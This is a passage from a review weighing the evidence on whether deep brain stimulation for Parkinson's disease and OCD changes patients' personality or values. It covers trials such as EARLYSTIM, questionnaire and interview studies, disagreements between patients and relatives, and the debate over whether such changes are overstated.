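A fall in sensitivity would move choices towards an even split, but this average moved away from an even split. It is therefore the best candidate in these experiments for a change in what patients preferred, though the individual results are much less clear. Of the 11 patients whose results Patel and colleagues list, seven bet high less often, three bet high more often, and one did not change. Their simple average fell only from 47% to 42%. The largest increase was in the patient who had bet high least often, and some of the largest decreases were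 in those who had bet high most often. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern when each person makes few choices, and each patient made only about 14 even-odds bets in each condition if the five cards came up equally often.

Even if the result were reliable, we could infer little from it about ordinary treatment. Patel and colleagues suggest that short bursts may raise activity in the STN, whereas prolonged stimulation suppresses it. The patients also received about 1 volt on average in the experiment, compared with almost 3 volts in their normal treatment.

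### Switching off a treatment for an hour

Switching off a therapeutic stimulator removes a possible influence on choice, but it also brings back symptoms. In the Cologne experiment, patients' average score for Parkinson's symptoms rose from 17 to 36 out of 108 when the current stopped. People who are stiff, shaking and uncomfortable may choose differently for that reason alone, and most can probably tell whether the stimulator is on. Even the blinding that Seinstra and colleagues arranged could not hide a patient's returning symptoms.

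Herz and colleagues point to tests of how quickly patients can stop a movement they have begun. Stimulation improved performance in some studies, worsened it in others, and made no difference in still others. In one study that found a benefit, stimulating the thalamus helped just as much, which suggests that patients did better because their symptoms had eased and not because of anything specific to the STN.

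The pauses also lasted only about 40 minutes to an hour, which may be too short for slower changes to fade. Seinstra and colleagues suggest that months of experiencing rewards under stimulation could gradually alter a patient's choices. An on-off comparison would miss such a change because it would be present in both states, like the factory supervisor's mania, which continued after doctors switched off his device. Researchers have to follow patients from before surgery to find it.

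These experiments measured how patients handled euros, points and virtual apples, not their moral values, and a patient who bets badly may still keep promises. Researchers could use the same method to test, with the device on and off, whether patients would return money paid to them by mistake or break a promise for a reward. Lower sensitivity could explain why patients who usually returned the money did so less often, as long as they still returned it more than half the time. If they began to keep it most of the time, lower sensitivity alone could not explain the change, and a change in their values would be a serious possibility.

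## Trials and cohort studies of personality after surgery

In studies that follow patients from before surgery, several things besides the stimulation can affect behaviour. The operation can have effects of its own, doctors usually lower the dose of dopamine drugs, and the Parkinson's disease advances. Patients who move more easily may also go out more, return to work or depend less on a spouse.

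### Disease, drugs, surgery and current

People with Parkinson's disease tend to be cautious, industrious and little interested in novelty, according to Wilt and colleagues. Many are also depressed or anxious, and estimates of how many have apathy, a loss of motivation, range from 17% to 70%. Dopamine drugs can relieve apathy, but they give some patients impulse control disorders, which lead them to gamble, overspend, gorge on sweets or become preoccupied with sex. When the dose falls after surgery, the gambling may stop and the apathy may return, and a family could easily attribute either change to the electrodes.

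Boel (2018), in *Cognitive functioning and psychiatric symptoms in Parkinson's disease*, describes two studies that help to separate the effects of surgery from those of stimulation. In one, patients still had trouble listing words that begin with a given letter when their stimulators were off, which suggests that surgery caused some of the impairment. In the other, some patients started stimulation immediately after surgery and others started three months later. Only those who started immediately declined on such tests, so stimulation probably contributed too. A year after surgery, the two groups performed alike.

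Neither design accounts for the disease, which progresses with or without surgery. To account for it, researchers need to randomly assign similar patients to surgery or to drugs alone, then compare the two groups.

### Two years with and without stimulation

The largest such comparison of behaviour described here comes from EARLYSTIM, a trial at 17 surgical centres in France and Germany. *Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone* (Lhommee, Wojtecki and colleagues, 2018) reports on its 251 patients, who had recently begun to have disabling movement problems despite their drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 124 patients to STN stimulation plus drugs and 127 to drugs alone, and rated their behaviour at the start and two years later on the Ardouin scale. This scale was designed for Parkinson's disease and includes excesses linked to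 dopamine drugs, such as compulsive gambling or shopping.

| Over two years | Stimulation and drugs | Drugs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Excess-dopamine behaviour score | Fell by 1.26 points | Rose by 1.12 points |
| Score for swings in mental state | Fell by 0.65 points | Fell by 0.02 points |
| Daily dose of dopamine drugs | Fell by 39% | Rose by 21% |
| Patients who stopped antidepressants | 12 | 4 |
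| Patients who started antipsychotics | 1 | 9 |
| Suicides | 2 | 1 |

The 2.38-point gap in excess-dopamine behaviour is far larger than chance would explain. Apathy and depression changed by similar amounts in the two groups, which is reassuring because such a large cut in dopamine drugs might have worsened both. There were too few suicides to support any conclusion about them.

Because patients were randomly assigned to surgery, this is strong evidence about the treatment as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the current. The drugs can cause the behaviours that the score measures, and by the end of the trial the two groups were taking very different doses. Lower doses could explain the whole gap even if the current had no effect on behaviour or made patients slightly more impulsive. To isolate the current's effect, researchers would have to implant stimulators in everyone, leave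 some of them off for two years and keep drug doses equal. Few doctors would put patients through brain surgery and then withhold the benefit for so long.

Everyone in the trial also knew who had a stimulator, so relief or hope may have affected the ratings. Medtronic, which makes stimulators, partly funded the trial. But hopeful answers can't so easily explain why doctors started antipsychotics in nine patients treated with drugs alone and in only one with a stimulator.

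A much smaller trial had already produced similar results. *Neurosurgery at an earlier stage of Parkinson disease* (2007) describes 20 patients who were paired by age, by the length and severity of their illness, and by its effects on their work and social lives, then randomly assigned, ten to surgery and ten to drugs. Over 18 months, psychiatric problems and anxiety lessened in the patients who had surgery. Their daily dose of levodopa also fell by 57%, while it rose by 12% in the others, so the change in medication could again explain the improvement.

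Other research supports that suspicion. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which operated and unoperated patients had impulse control disorders of similar severity after 12 months. The operated patients had improved at first, largely because their drug doses were lower. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) found in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that these disorders became less common after surgery in most before-and-after studies. On-off experiments, which avoid the change in drug dose, gave more mixed results.

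A man who stops gambling when his medication is reduced may have disapproved of gambling all along, so a better score on the Ardouin scale does not mean that his values have changed. The improvement suggests, though, that his behaviour just before surgery was a poor guide to what he was like before he fell ill.

### The characteristics patients most feared losing

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, came closer to measuring what patients care about. They recruited 52 people with Parkinson's disease who were waiting for surgery at the Cleveland Clinic, most of them for stimulation of the STN. Each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The most common category was positive emotion, which included humour, optimism, confidence and sociability. Other categories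 covered kindness, mental ability, self-discipline and physical ability, and one called "mixed character virtues" included integrity, loyalty to family and faith in God.

The patients then rated how strongly they showed each characteristic by marking a point on a visual analogue scale, a line that runs from least to most. Researchers turn the position of the mark into a number. A care partner, usually the patient's spouse, rated the patient on the same three characteristics. Both repeated the ratings six and twelve months after surgery, and 49 pairs completed all three rounds.

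Patients' and care partners' ratings both rose on average after surgery. For individual patients, Merner and colleagues counted a change as meaningful if a rating at six months differed from the rating before surgery by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. By this rule, four patients declined on at least one characteristic, 23 increased on at least one, and 22 did neither. The care partners' ratings were similar, with declines in four patients and increases in 21. Of the five declines in patients' own ratings, two were in mental ability and only one was in a character virtue.

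The threshold is a statistical convention, and Merner and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match what matters in a patient's life. Many changes may also pass it, in either direction, whatever the treatment does. If the standard deviation is that of the changes themselves, and the changes form a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% will lie beyond the threshold. In this study, 43 of the 147 ratings (29%) did. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number, because 38 of the 43 were rises, and changes centred on zero would have split about evenly between rises and falls.

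The researchers had no comparison group of similar patients without surgery, so they can't show that the treatment caused the rises. Patients may have rated themselves low beforehand because they were anxious about the brain operation, or high afterwards because they wanted it to have been worthwhile. But another year of Parkinson's disease should have lowered the ratings. Patients whose movement improved most did not reliably gain more on the three characteristics, so relief from stiffness and tremor may not be the main reason for the rises.

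A higher rating also does not always mean an improvement. The factory supervisor and his wife might both have rated him more sociable in the months before he became manic. And since patients chose the characteristics they feared losing, the three ratings could not capture a new fault, such as gambling. Merner and colleagues partly addressed this by asking how far the patient's thoughts, feelings and actions had stayed the same since the first symptom of the disease.

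Someone can show more or less of a valued characteristic without any change in their values. Suppose a woman prizes generosity but is too stiff and tired before surgery to help her neighbours. Afterwards she helps them again and her rating for generosity rises, though she cares about it as much as before. If she instead stopped caring about generosity but kept helping out of habit, her rating would stay the same even though she had lost a value. Researchers could look for such a loss by asking patients again after surgery which characteristics they would most fear losing, and why.

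### Impulsivity and other traits

In Oslo, Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients before surgery and after three months of STN stimulation, for *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*. After stimulation, patients scored lower on persistence, the tendency to keep going despite frustration, and on self-transcendence, which covers spirituality and a sense of connection with something beyond oneself. Relatives rated them as more likely to act without thinking ahead, but the patients didn't report this change.

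Pham and colleagues argue that the stimulation is probably responsible. Dopamine drugs promote impulsivity, and the patients were taking only about half as much as before, which should have made them less impulsive. This argument is stronger for acting without forethought than for low persistence, because lower doses can cause apathy, and apathetic people also give up easily.

The evidence for any of the three changes is fragile. The researchers compared 17 scores without adjusting for the number of tests and found three "significant" differences. Chance would have produced about one on average even if nothing had changed. Only 17 relatives completed the impulsivity questionnaire both times, and the study had no comparison group that had not had surgery.

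Only the fall in persistence was still clear after a year. Pham, Skogseid and colleagues (2021) report in *Impulsivity in Parkinson's disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation* that the average score fell from 2.4 before surgery to 1.8 afterwards, while healthy people averaged 3.1. Self-transcendence fell by only 0.3 points, and both this and the change in relatives' ratings could easily be due to chance. Patients whose drug doses fell most did not reliably lose more persistence, which counts somewhat against the apathy explanation.

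In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, Arten and Hamdan (2025) compared 23 Parkinson's patients who had stimulators, 23 who took only drugs and 23 people without the disease. They did not test patients before surgery. They measured the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress) and openness to experience. Patients with stimulators scored reliably lower on extraversion than those on drugs, with an average of 23.0 against 27.6, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the other four traits. They also performed similarly on tests of executive function, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and resist distraction.

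Arten and Hamdan conclude that stimulation had no significant impact on either. But groups of 23 are too small to rule out modest effects, and the difference in extraversion is hard to interpret because the patients with stimulators had been ill for an average of 17 years, compared with 8.7 for the others, and also scored higher for depression. The longer illness alone could have made them less outgoing.

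Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, compared DBS with a pump that delivers levodopa into the gut. They asked 17 patients with stimulators, 15 with pumps and a close relative of each to look back and judge how the patient had changed. In each group, about two-thirds of patients reported becoming less conscientious, and most relatives reported more neuroticism. The pump sends no current into the brain, so stimulation cannot be the only cause of such reports. The reports are also weak evidence of real change, because Scharfenort and colleagues counted a trait as changed whenever the answers leaned even slightly in one direction.

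Extraversion may be an exception. Twelve of the 17 patients with stimulators reported becoming less outgoing, which fits Arten and Hamdan's result, while patients with pumps tended to see themselves as more outgoing. Scharfenort and colleagues suggest that the lower drug doses after DBS may be partly responsible. Lower doses would not explain Arten and Hamdan's result, since their patients took similar doses with and without stimulators.

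### Trait by trait

Wilt and colleagues sorted the studies available in 2021 by trait. The counts below cover most of the normal personality traits in their review, and impulsivity. "Mixed" means a study found a change on some measures and none on others, or had no clear result.

| Trait | Studies with no change | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty seeking | 2 | 1 mixed or lower, 1 mixed or higher |
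| Harm avoidance (worry and caution) | 3 | 1 higher |
| Reward dependence (need for approval) | 3 | 1 mixed or lower |
| Persistence | 2 | 1 lower |
| Self-directedness | 3 | None |
| Cooperativeness | 3 | None |
| Self-transcendence | 1 | 1 lower, 1 mixed or higher |
| Extraversion | 0 | 1 mixed or lower |
| Agreeableness | 0 | 1 mixed or lower |
| Openness | 0 | 1 mixed or lower |
| Conscientiousness | 1 | None |
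| Neuroticism | 2 | None |
| Impulsivity | 1 | 1 mixed or higher, 1 higher |

Wilt and colleagues conclude that there is very little evidence that any trait changes after DBS. Several of them also worked on the Cleveland study of feared losses, so the two publications are not fully independent. Wilt and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies were small and likely to detect only the strongest effects. Pham and colleagues, for example, calculated in 2015 that they needed 34 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of half a standard deviation. To detect a shift half that size, they would have needed about four times as many.

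In the review's few studies of goals and values, patients generally reported being better able to pursue work, leisure and social life after surgery, which is a change in what they could do. One study measured how important such goals were to patients, which is closer to measuring values, and found that some goals became more important and others less so. Patients' priorities may shift simply because they have achieved one goal and turn to the next.

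The entries for the Big Five come almost entirely from one study, which is also the only randomized trial in the review. In *Psychiatric and social outcome after deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease* (2016), Cath, Figee and colleagues randomly assigned 65 patients to stimulation of the globus pallidus internus and 63 to stimulation of the STN, so the trial has no randomized comparison between surgery and no surgery. A year later, they found no psychiatric differences between the groups. Boel, whose thesis covers the same trial, reports that the groups also did not differ in personality.

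This is good evidence that the choice between these two targets makes little difference to personality. Both groups changed slightly on several measures after surgery, but the trial had no unoperated patients for comparison, so it can't show whether stimulation at either target caused the changes. EARLYSTIM did have unoperated patients, but its behavioural analysis covered psychiatric symptoms and problem behaviour, not the Big Five.

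### Averages and individual patients

An average can stay the same while individual patients change a great deal in opposite directions. *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation* reports that, six months after surgery, impulsive and compulsive behaviour had become noticeably worse in 27% of 55 patients and noticeably better in 29%.

A large average improvement can hide harm to a few patients. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a study of 217 patients who received STN stimulation. Of the 23 who had an impulse control disorder before surgery, 22 had recovered completely a year later. But eight patients developed a new disorder after surgery, though some of them might have developed it without an operation.

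Part of the variation between patients is noise, because people answer the same questionnaire differently from one year to the next. In the one-year study by Pham and colleagues, novelty seeking rose by only 0.5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was 2.9 points, almost as large as the spread between patients before surgery (3.3). Some patients may have changed substantially in each direction, or they may have answered carelessly or in a different mood. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by measuring how much the scores of unoperated patients change over the same period. If the changes varied more among operated patients, that would suggest that the treatment affects different people in opposite ways.

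Small studies are especially likely to miss rare changes. In the study by Merner and colleagues, four of 49 patients (8%) declined, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. If one patient in 200 changed as drastically as the factory supervisor did, a study of that size would have a 78% chance of including no such patient. Patients also drop out of longer studies. Boel warns that those who completed the three- and five-year follow-ups were probably a select group, since patients who do well are more likely to stay.

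## What patients and relatives report

A questionnaire score can show that a patient has become less persistent or less outgoing, but not what the patient or family thinks of the change. Researchers have therefore interviewed patients and the people who live with them.

### Better movement, trouble at home

For *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues interviewed 29 French patients with Parkinson's disease before surgery for STN stimulation on both sides of the brain, and again 18 to 24 months after it. Movement, daily activities and quality of life improved, and thinking did not get worse. But social adjustment did not improve. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only nine of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to work.

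De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) compare these patients with their own in *Becoming more oneself?* and report that 19 of the 29 also felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. One patient said, "I haven't found myself again after the operation". Some who felt this way were also apathetic. Others had grown so used to being disabled that they did not at first trust their recovered bodies.

Schüpbach and colleagues are cautious about the cause. They describe people facing sudden changes in their lives after a successful operation, and they recommend psychological and social support before and after it. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues, 2023), a review of nine interview studies with 117 caregivers, quotes a wife who said, "Before, when he was sick, we were a perfect couple". Now her husband wanted to go out and meet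 new people, and she would rather have had him docile again. Her complaint fits Schüpbach and colleagues' account, because he may have wanted to go out all along.

The French results are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Cavallieri and colleagues rate the study's quality as low and list no method for analysing the study's interviews. The study also didn't include similar couples who did not choose surgery, so it can't show how many of the 17 would have quarrelled anyway.

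### More oneself, or less

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder 6 to 91 months after surgery for stimulation of the nucleus accumbens. They deliberately left "personality" undefined and asked patients whether they felt, thought or acted differently, and whether they had changed as a person. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one said she had become less herself.

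A yes-or-no questionnaire would have obscured what these patients meant. Some of the 13 said they had become a completely different person and others said they were the same person as ever, but both groups meant that they were now who they were without the disorder. A man whom the researchers call Peter said that he had not changed, and then that he needed to get used to himself, because he now heard himself accepting invitations on the spot.

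De Haan and colleagues suggest that people use "changed as a person" to mean either that someone behaves differently towards others or that their convictions have changed. Most of their patients had become more open and assertive but had kept their views and values. Some said they had always held the same opinions and only now dared to voice them.

This is the most direct testimony about values in any of the interview studies, and it is reassuring. But the researchers chose patients for variety, and therapists sometimes recommended people who had unusual experiences or expressed themselves well, so we can't infer from 13 out of 18 how common the experience is. The researchers also didn't measure values separately from what patients said about themselves.

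The account of one patient, "Janet", also fits that conclusion less well. Before surgery, she let unfriendly remarks pass because keeping a friendship mattered more to her than her feelings about them. Afterwards she stopped doing so and lost several friends. She also became less interested in other people and less willing to help them. By her own description, she had reversed the order of two things she cared about, which is closer to a change of values than Mr. B.'s liking for Johnny Cash. She did not much like the result, but she thought that this was who she really was and that the disorder had made her give way to others.

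Patients can also welcome a change that feels foreign or dislike one they accept as their own, so it is not enough to ask whether a change is good. One woman found her new sexual desire so alien that it seemed to belong to somebody standing next to her. She felt like herself again in that respect after her therapist adjusted the settings, so the stimulation was a likely cause. She was also the one patient who felt less herself overall, mainly because she now lost her temper easily. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that her short temper was new.

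People with Parkinson's disease describe similar feelings. For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 patients after surgery about self-estrangement, the sense of no longer being oneself. Patients who had felt more alienated by their illness before the operation felt more estranged after it. The estrangement that some of them noticed under stimulation may therefore have begun with the disease. But they described both periods after surgery, and people who feel estranged now may remember having felt more estranged in the past than they did.

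Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020), in *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, relied less on memory by interviewing 11 patients, each with a caregiver, before surgery and again nine months after it. Participants described changes for better and for worse, and only some of them attributed these to the stimulation. Some patients seemed to return to who they had been before the disease. One caregiver said friends were delighted to see the patient's old self back, and added, "he's back, so I'm not alone again". According to Cavallieri and colleagues, the changes in this study were most pronounced where the disease was progressing.

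It is harder to say what counts as a change when treatment restores an earlier trait. A man who becomes sociable again after surgery has changed a great deal since the month before it, but may hardly differ from the man he was ten years earlier.

### Two accounts of the same patient

Mr. B. appears again, as "Adrian", in the interviews of de Haan and colleagues. He believed he had become the man he would have been if he had not fallen ill at 13, and he saw his father's habits in his own new behaviour. His wife was glad he suffered less, but felt that "This is not the man I married". She said he talked to strangers in shops, failed to notice when he annoyed people, and told friends at length about brain stimulation without asking about their lives. She had become reluctant to go out with him. The couple tried other stimulation settings, but his compulsions came back immediately.

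Several researchers have systematically asked patients and relatives the same questions. Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2015) interviewed 27 Parkinson's patients and their caregivers before STN surgery and up to a year after it. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes*, Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023) used a questionnaire about behaviour linked to the frontal lobes. In Tel Aviv, 48 patients and their families completed it before surgery and about 16 months afterwards. Scharfenort and colleagues asked only for judgements from memory.

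| What they reported after DBS | Patients | Relatives or caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any personality change (Lewis and colleagues) | 6 of 27 | 10 of 23 |
| Average worsening in apathy (Levy and colleagues) | 1.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Average worsening in disinhibition (Levy and colleagues) | 1.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Agreeableness (Scharfenort and colleagues) | 8 of 17 saw a rise | 7 of 17 saw a fall |

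In the interviews by Lewis and colleagues, at least four caregivers must have seen a change in a patient who reported none. Caregivers described two patients as more selfish, two as overestimating themselves, and one as behaving like a teenager. None of the six patients who noticed a change in themselves described it this way. Three said they had become quieter, more serious or less motivated, two reported more fun or a change for the better, and one reported a different awareness of life.

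The totals are less secure. If patients and caregivers were two unrelated groups, a gap of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. De Haan and colleagues also object that Lewis and colleagues began with a yes-or-no question and apparently followed up only when the answer was yes, in which case Peter would have answered no and been asked nothing more. A husband who feels like himself again could answer no and his wife, who finds him transformed, could answer yes, even if they agreed about everything he had done.

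Lewis and colleagues found that standard scales did not adequately reflect the changes people perceived. The scales may be too crude, or some of the perceptions may have been mistaken.

Patients and families in Tel Aviv gave similar ratings before surgery and differed only afterwards, which counts against the idea that relatives always judge more harshly. The size of the gap is uncertain because Levy and colleagues call the worsening that families saw statistically significant in one passage and give borderline figures in another. All the patients and caregivers still considered the declines tolerable given the overall improvement.

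The evidence that patients and relatives disagree about agreeableness is also weak. Scharfenort and colleagues give the number of relatives who saw a fall as seven in their results but four in their abstract. They report a probability of 0.008 that chance would produce such a difference, but they made ten comparisons between patients and relatives, on five traits under two treatments, and a strict correction for this would raise the figure to 0.08. Patients with drug pumps did not reliably disagree with their relatives, but this contrast is weak evidence about stimulation because the patients with stimulators had typically been treated for four years and those with pumps for six months.

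Nor do relatives always see something different. Merner and colleagues, for example, found similar average ratings from patients and care partners.

### Why the accounts differ

A patient may fail to notice a change because the stimulation has affected their ability to notice it. De Haan and colleagues compare this to drunkenness, since drunk people rarely think their drinking is a problem. The factory supervisor never accepted that he had been manic. Poor insight would also explain why the relatives in Oslo saw patients acting without forethought when the patients did not, and why ratings in Tel Aviv diverged only after surgery.

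But relatives change too. A wife who has spent years managing her husband's pills, meals and outings may lose that role within weeks. Cavallieri and colleagues report that many caregivers complained that patients now did things without consulting them. Thomson and colleagues mention the "burden of normality", the difficulty of adjusting to no longer being ill, an idea first developed for people who had had epilepsy surgery. In another study led by Lewis, more than half the caregivers considered the outcome unfavourable for themselves after a year, and they were more depressed and anxious than the rest. Their unhappiness may have made them judge patients more harshly, or it may have resulted from patients changing for the worse.

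An outside rater can help to choose between these explanations. Levy and colleagues had clinicians, patients and caregivers rate how intelligible the patients' speech was on a six-point scale. The average rating fell by 0.33 points among clinicians, 0.56 among patients and 0.83 among caregivers. Clinicians, who had no stake in the relationship, saw the smallest decline, and patients noticed it too. Speech is easier to judge than character, and clinicians are used to hearing slurred voices. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the relative's rating is correct and that a patient who rates differently lacks insight.

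A patient and a relative may also see the same behavior accurately and report it honestly, but judge it by different standards. A patient who spent 20 years on compulsions may feel considerate compared with those years because he now comes to family dinners. His wife, who accepted his absence as a symptom, may now expect him to listen when he is there.

Memory also makes these reports harder to interpret. Scharfenort and colleagues asked patients and relatives to compare the present with a time several years earlier, before a treatment they had hopes and fears about. A couple who regret the operation might remember the earlier years as happier than they were. Faulty recall cannot be the main explanation for the Tel Aviv results, because families there had rated the patients before surgery, but relatives' standards for a high score could have changed between ratings.

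Relatives who agree that someone has changed may still disagree about whether stimulation caused the change. Cavallieri and colleagues describe interviews with ten patients who had developed psychiatric symptoms from stimulation, and with their spouses. Many spouses thought the new behaviour belonged to the patient's "real" or "younger" personality. Those who had seen the patient's mental state change with the settings were more likely to consider the behaviour inauthentic and beyond the patient's control. Spouses' judgments of authenticity may therefore depend partly on whether they have seen the effects of adjusting the stimulator.

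De Haan and colleagues conclude that the therapist has to weigh both accounts. Only the patient can know things such as whether an impulse feels foreign, but the patient may have impaired insight. The relative sees how the patient treats other people, but has to live with the results and may never have known the patient well. Nine of the 18 patients tried to settle the question for themselves by thinking back to the time before their illness, though someone who fell ill at 13 can only compare himself as an adult with himself as a child.

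Another weakness of self-reports about values is that people judge their own conduct by their own standards. If a man comes to care less about other people's feelings, he may also stop thinking it rude to interrupt, and then he will rate himself as considerate as ever. His wife would notice the interruptions, but they alone would not tell her whether his values had changed.

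## The dispute over whether personality change is overstated

*Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, a 2018 review by Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, argued that ethicists' writing about DBS and the self had gone well beyond the evidence. Gilbert had led the interviews about self-estrangement a year earlier, so he accepted that some patients feel changed. But he and his co-authors doubted that anyone had shown how often this happens or that stimulation causes it.

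The abbreviation PIAAAS stands for what ethicists feared DBS might alter: personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and self. Agency is the ability to act on one's intentions, autonomy is governing one's own life, and authenticity is having feelings and actions that are really one's own.

### From 1,535 articles to eight studies

The reviewers' search found 1,535 articles. Only 64 were first-hand studies, in which researchers examined or interviewed patients themselves. The reviewers sorted these into three groups.

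| First-hand studies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not support a direct link between DBS and PIAAAS | 43 | 67% |
| Offered marginal evidence or described a single case | 13 | 20% |
| Offered more substantial evidence of a link | 8 | 12.5% |

The samples in the last eight studies add up to 211 patients, but some patients appear in more than one study. Two studies, for example, describe the same 29 French patients, whom Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed. Without the repeats, the total is 168. None of the eight studies had a control group, so none could show that stimulation caused any personality changes.

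Gilbert and his co-authors also accused ethicists of basing large claims on a few striking quotations. The best known comes from one of the French patients, and the two publications translate it differently, one as "I feel like an electric doll" and the other as "I am an electric doll". The first could be a wry joke, while the second, taken literally, might be a delusion. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, repeat this criticism but mix up which version the 2018 review called a mistranslation.

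Some ethicists cited the remark as a sign that stimulation threatens agency. Schüpbach and colleagues had presented it as an example of altered body image, which they thought might come from difficulty accepting the implanted hardware. Snoek, de Haan and two colleagues replied that agency and body image are hard to separate, because people act through their bodies. That is a fair point in general, but it doesn't tell us what this patient meant. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) point out in a rejoinder to their critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, that only the full transcript or another interview could settle that.

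### When missing evidence counts

The 43 studies that did not support a link make up most of the case that personality change is overstated, and Snoek and colleagues object that the review gives almost no information about them. Researchers might have looked for changes and found none, found changes and blamed the illness, or recorded tremor and stiffness and never asked about such changes. As an example, Snoek and colleagues cite de Haan's own 2013 paper on how stimulation changed patients' experience of themselves and the world, which the review had classed as reaching no direct conclusion about PIAAAS.

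The search terms may also have missed relevant studies, because a doctor whose patient becomes reckless will probably write "hypomania" rather than "loss of authenticity". Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they did not attempt a systematic review.

Whether a study's silence is evidence of no effect depends on how likely the study was to notice the effect if it existed. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

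odds of an effect afterwards = odds before × P(nothing found, if there is an effect) / P(nothing found, if there is none)

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that DBS changes personality in a sizeable minority of patients. A careful study would detect this effect 80% of the time if it were real and wrongly report it 10% of the time if it were not. If the study finds no effect, the odds are multiplied by 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, and the probability of an effect falls from 50% to 18%. Suppose instead that the study is about tremor, and its doctors would mention personality changes 5% of the time if the effect were real and 1% of the time if it were not. If they mention none, the odds are multiplied by 0.95 / 0.99, or 0.96, and the probability falls only to 49%.

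Forty-three such tremor studies would together lower the probability to about 15%, slightly lower than the one careful study would. But this assumes that each had an independent chance of detecting the effect. If they all used the same symptom scales, they would tend to miss the same changes, and the other forty-two would add little to the first.

Shaw and colleagues describe a case that illustrates what a symptom scale can miss. "Ms. L" received DBS for severe Tourette's syndrome, a disorder that causes involuntary movements and sounds called tics. Fifteen weeks after surgery, her urge to tic had fallen significantly, which would have counted as a success on a tic scale. But she had also gone from shy to outgoing, and her family noticed changes in her political and religious views. They felt she was no longer herself and asked for the device to be removed, though she felt "really great"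 and preferred the way she was now.

Her case is closer to a change of values than most, though political and religious views can change without a change in what a person cares about. The doctors who reported it thought it unlikely that the current had changed her views directly, because she had none of the other psychiatric side effects associated with that target. They suggested that she had found suppressed sides of herself once tics no longer held her back socially. Their argument against a direct effect is another argument from missing evidence, and it works only if such an effect would probably have brought other symptoms.

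Some researchers have looked directly for personality change, and their results deserve more weight than the lack of reported changes in a study of tremor. Wilt and colleagues found little evidence of change in any trait, and most patients in the Cleveland study kept or gained the characteristics they had feared losing. These findings are evidence against large changes in most patients, but much weaker evidence against rare changes or changes in values.

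### How common is "rare"?

The 2018 review called reported personality changes extremely rare because only some of 168 patients had described them, while about 150,000 people worldwide had received DBS. But the fraction is small mostly because researchers had asked only those 168 patients, about 0.1% of the total, whether their personality had changed.

Snoek and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the denominator. In Gilbert's own interviews, eight of 17 patients (47%) reported some self-estrangement, which would be about 70,500 people if the same share applied to everyone with an implant. This figure is no more reliable. Even if the 17 patients had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 72%. They were not a random sample, and a patient can feel estranged without any change in values.

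Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree with the review that the changes are relatively rare and that ethicists should say so. They think the concern has been exaggerated but should not be dismissed. Snoek and colleagues describe the frequency as unknown, which is the safer reading. Raised mood from stimulation is not especially rare, for example, but nobody has a comparable figure for changes in values.

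A count also depends on which changes researchers include. Snoek and colleagues complain that the review lumps six concepts together without defining them or saying how large a change must be to count. One can change without the others. When Mosley and colleagues interviewed ten patients who had developed psychiatric symptoms after surgery, none thought that DBS had changed their identity, but some felt that it had overridden their autonomy. A researcher counting "PIAAAS changes" in this group could report none or several, depending on which concepts they included.

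Even counts from the same interviews differ. De Haan and colleagues report that 19 of the 29 French patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Bluhm, Cabrera and McKenzie (2020), in *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation*, count three who no longer felt like themselves. Gilbert and colleagues reply that they meant PIAAAS only as shorthand for a change in any of the six, not as a single thing. This answers the charge of confusion but makes a single rate for the whole group even harder to interpret.

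### Does it matter what caused the change?

Gilbert and his co-authors wanted controlled trials to establish whether stimulation itself causes the changes. Pugh and colleagues doubt that trials can always do this. They consider three possible results of comparing a patient with stimulation on and off. If the patient changes under stimulation without getting better, and the change disappears when the current stops, the current is probably responsible. If the patient gets better without changing, this shows that relief alone does not always cause a change. But if the patient gets better and changes at the same time, and both effects disappear together, either the current or the relief could explain the change.

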